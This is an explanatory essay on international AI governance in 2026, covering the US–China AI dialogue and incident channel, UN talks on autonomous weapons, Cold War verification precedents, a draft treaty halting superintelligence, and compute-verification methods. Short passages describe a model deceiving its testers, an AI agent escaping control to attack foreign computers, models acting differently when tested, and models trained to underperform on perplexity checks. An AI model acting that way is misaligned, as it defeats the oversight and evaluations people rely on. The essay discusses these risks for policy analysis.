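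Beijing does not appear to have described the pledge in Bessent's terms. In its account of the leaders' talks in September, China used the phrase "always under human control" and mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). China has used similar language about AI in general since 2023, so Bessent's account is plausible. But a general principle is easier to accept than a limit on military operations, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting the two leaders publicly disagreed about AI rules, with Xi calling for cooperation and Trump rejecting global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

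The Lima statement is the firmer of the two until both governments publish the same text. It is narrower, but each side has told its own officials and the rest of the world what it accepted.

### International rules on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The agreement does not yet restrict any weapon, and it leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

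The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block or weaken a text. Because the convention deals with conventional weapons, the new rules would not cover AI in nuclear command. They could still lower the risk of nuclear war indirectly, if they made it less likely that a machine's mistake would start fighting between nuclear powers.

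Compliance would be difficult to check. A drone that a pilot steers and one that picks its own targets can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. Rules could require armed forces to record who approved each attack, which would help investigators, but a country that had broken the rules would have a strong incentive to withhold or alter the records.

Countries that want a binding ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after talks under that convention disappointed them. In a sign of broad support, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they could stay out of this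 one too.

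## US–China talks and proposed treaties on advanced AI

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build. Researchers have drafted treaties that would set such limits, but these depend on verification, which means each side checking that the others comply.

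### What the two governments agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of the AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

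CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. This difference probably matters little for now, but a later administration could return to the term's older meaning and argue that the American text does not cover most AI.

Both texts mention a "next" exchange because talks had already begun. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had met in New York before the summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats. The Biden administration had also held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement.

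Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight outcomes. It also reports that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a military AI system made a mistake at sea, that memorandum might be more useful than the AI channel.

Trump and Xi both rejected calls from American technology companies to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

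### The Shenzhen meeting

Scott Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods could help a good deal, because China's existing tests mostly cover what chatbots say.

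Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced the pledge on human involvement in military decisions.

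Neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue by 5 December. The two governments may count the talks in Shenzhen as the November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but they will also have to discuss tariffs, which will leave less time for AI. The trade truce runs out on 10 January (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

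### What the incident channel still needs

The governments have not defined what counts as an AI incident. An American AI agent breaking into a Chinese bank presumably would. It is less clear whether the term covers a company's discovery that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, although this might be the other country's earliest warning of a shared danger.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war. They also promised advance notice of some missile tests. An AI agreement could likewise list events that require notification, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control and attacking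 foreign computers.

Public statements also do not establish who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A channel can fail because one side does not answer, as when Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Frequent test messages between named technical staff would help build that habit.

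Governments will also be reluctant to report their own accidents. A report could reveal how advanced a country's models are, and China might expect Washington to cite it as a reason to tighten chip controls. The channel is therefore most likely to work for incidents that the other side would soon notice anyway. A government could then share what defenders need to know, such as how to recognise an escaped AI agent, without describing the underlying model.

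### Trump and Xi on global rules

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported the phrase as "globalist regulation", which is more compatible with domestic rules, and perhaps with a deal Trump negotiates personally with Xi.

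Xi's call for coordination is more favourable to a treaty, but China has given up nothing for it so far. A country that is behind gains from an agreement that restrains the country ahead, and Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. He also used the summit to call for wider adoption of AI. Trump has accepted the idea of minimum guardrails but ruled out most of the ways to put them into practice. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. An offer by either side to accept inspections would be much better evidence that it wanted limits.

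### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but countries did not agree on inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but also developed weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive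 programme in 1969.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the laboratory, but the Soviet explanation persuaded some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

Meselson later led the team that disproved it. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team calculated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram.

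Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites, but the visits ended within a few years and never included the main military laboratories.

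Foreign governments therefore failed for more than 15 years to establish the size of a programme employing tens of thousands of people, even after an accident that killed dozens. The programme was easy to hide because the same laboratory can do both harmless and prohibited work, which is also true of AI. Frontier training is easier to spot than a biological laboratory because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Research on better training methods is no easier to spot, because a small group can do much of it in an ordinary office.

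### An arms treaty with working inspections

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, counted the missiles and watched their destruction.

It was harder to make sure that nobody built more of the banned missiles. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked what came out of its gates. They used a large X-ray machine to confirm that a missile was the permitted kind, without needing to see how it worked.

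This continuous monitoring ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. While the inspections lasted, they worked for the missiles and factories they covered. AI inspectors would face a problem similar to the one at Votkinsk, because the same chips can train a prohibited model or serve customers. But a data centre can switch between the two uses in minutes, so occasional visits would prove little.

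### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most dangerous AI development while letting people keep using existing AI.

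The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit, and DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times that limit.

Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need three days. The coalition would therefore have to find nearly all the large clusters at the start, which could be difficult. If SemiAnalysis is right, China has the equivalent of about a million smuggled H100s, which it would have to declare for the register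 to be complete.

Better methods let developers do more with the same computing power, so counting chips would not be enough. The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, such as work on training models with fewer chips. Inspectors could interview researchers. Member countries would protect whistleblowers and accept that other countries would spy on them to check compliance.

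A member that suspected a violation could ask for an inspection. The coalition would restrict chip supplies to countries that did not join. If a country persisted in dangerous development, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its project and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. This resembles MAIM, except that a treaty would define the violation in advance and give a suspected country a chance to clear itself. Enforcement against a nuclear power would carry the same risk of escalation.

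The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Another serious objection is that the research ban would let governments decide what scientists may study and publish, which American courts might well reject. The halt would also have no fixed end, because it depends on researchers finding a way to develop superintelligence safely, and nobody knows whether that would take five years or 50. During that time a small international body would hold great power over a valuable technology.

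The draft would also be less effective now than when it appeared, because it mainly limits the training of new models, and existing models have since become much better at AI research. A country could run thousands of copies of them on permitted chips to look for more efficient training methods. A treaty signed in 2027 would also have to require monitoring of what existing models do.

Supporters can reply that weaker treaties might not prevent superintelligence, and that a strict limit is easier to enforce because any large training run is a clear violation. Support for the draft depends heavily on how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent might prefer safety tests and incident reports, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent would accept much greater losses of freedom and economic growth.

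### How inspectors could check

No single method would reveal every violation, so most proposals combine several. The table compares the main ones.

| Method | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Use many small sites | In use |
| Records of chip production and sales | New chips and their first buyers | Smuggling and front companies | Partly in use |
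| Visits to data centres | The number and type of chips | Keep other chips elsewhere | Usable once states agree |
| Location checks built into chips | Registered chips that have moved | Tamper with chips or never register them | Early versions exist |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Many chips training one model | Use methods that need less communication | Needs development |
| Repeating samples of recorded work | False records of what chips did | Do prohibited work on hidden chips | Research stage |
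| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Secret projects and research | Intimidate or isolate staff | In use, but unreliable |

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted computer. If the response arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The check could show that a chip registered in Texas had not moved to Asia, but not which building it was in. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in.

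Network monitoring relies on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model together than when they serve customers. A full set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, while a chatbot's answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips so that the chips could still answer questions but could hardly train together. However, developers have found ways to reduce training traffic. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual.

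Inspectors could check what chips had been doing by repeating some of their work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later produce the training record, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would not need to rerun much, because if 1 per cent of the segments were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time.

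The rerun could take place on a sealed computer that both countries had examined. The computer would report only whether the results matched, so inspectors would not take away the model weights. Building a computer that rival intelligence services both trust would be difficult, because each would worry that the other had hidden a way to steal data or falsify results.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent kinds of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people. If three independent checks each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all three about 6 per cent of the time. But the paper also finds that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Governments could begin with satellites, chip records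 and site visits, which might be enough to enforce a limit on very large training runs but not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much lower limit.

### What a treaty should limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but a fixed limit on it allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would match a run 64 times as large today, which is about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. To keep the limit effective, the parties would have to lower it regularly or ban research into more efficient algorithms.

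A treaty could instead limit capabilities, for instance by prohibiting models that can design a biological weapon. This would target the danger more directly, without restricting large but harmless models. However, developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Two governments would also have to agree on the tests and keep the questions secret from their own developers.

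A treaty could also limit how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. Such a rule would apply before a rapid increase in capability, so it would be especially valuable to people who fear an intelligence explosion. It would also be among the hardest to check, because a company may use the same AI agents for routine software work and for improving its next model. Inspectors would need detailed access to records that companies guard closely.

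### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

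OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half and the correct word after that a probability of one eighth, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is 4. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. More capable models usually score lower, and anyone with access to a model can calculate its score with little computation, without first agreeing on what counts as a dangerous ability.

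Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

These are strong objections. Companies that cheat on tests normally try to make a model look better, but under a perplexity limit they would want it to look worse, which is much easier. A developer could train a capable model to predict the test text badly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text. It can also give the model goals its developers did not intend, so a limit on perplexity alone might make loss of control more likely.

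Perplexity would be more useful alongside other measures, such as computing power and tests of hacking or AI research ability, because an inspector could then look for a model whose results were inconsistent.

An agreement among American laboratories would also need support from governments. Agreeing to delay products could break competition laws, and the agreement would not bind Chinese developers. A limit that stopped only the leading developers would let others catch up, which the US government would probably resist. Congress could make a voluntary limit legally binding by passing the SAFE AI Act, which would give the federal government power to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would restrain both countries only if China accepted a similar one.

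### What other states can do

Middle powers, countries with less influence than the United States and China, have some leverage because the AI chip industry depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries form a coalition, renounce superintelligence themselves, and restrict trade with countries that keep pursuing it. As the coalition grew, the United States and China would lose more trade by staying outside it.

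The suppliers would be taking a large risk. South Korea and Japan rely on American protection, and every supplier would lose export income. Their pressure would also take time to work, since the big developers could keep using the chips they already had. A coalition would be more likely to succeed if it asked for something modest, such as inspections of the largest data centres, and if no member had to act alone.

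Smaller states have started a major treaty before. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and ten years later it was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the negotiations succeeded only after the United States and the Soviet Union both decided they wanted the treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons.

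Recent initiatives ask for much less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still complement the US–China channel, because companies usually know about an incident before their governments do.

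On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance. These could give smaller countries a common account of the risks.

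A year is very short for a treaty with inspections. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to lead the work. The Security Council could not enforce a framework against the United States or China, because each can veto its actions. The Soviet Union had the same power when others suspected it of making biological weapons.
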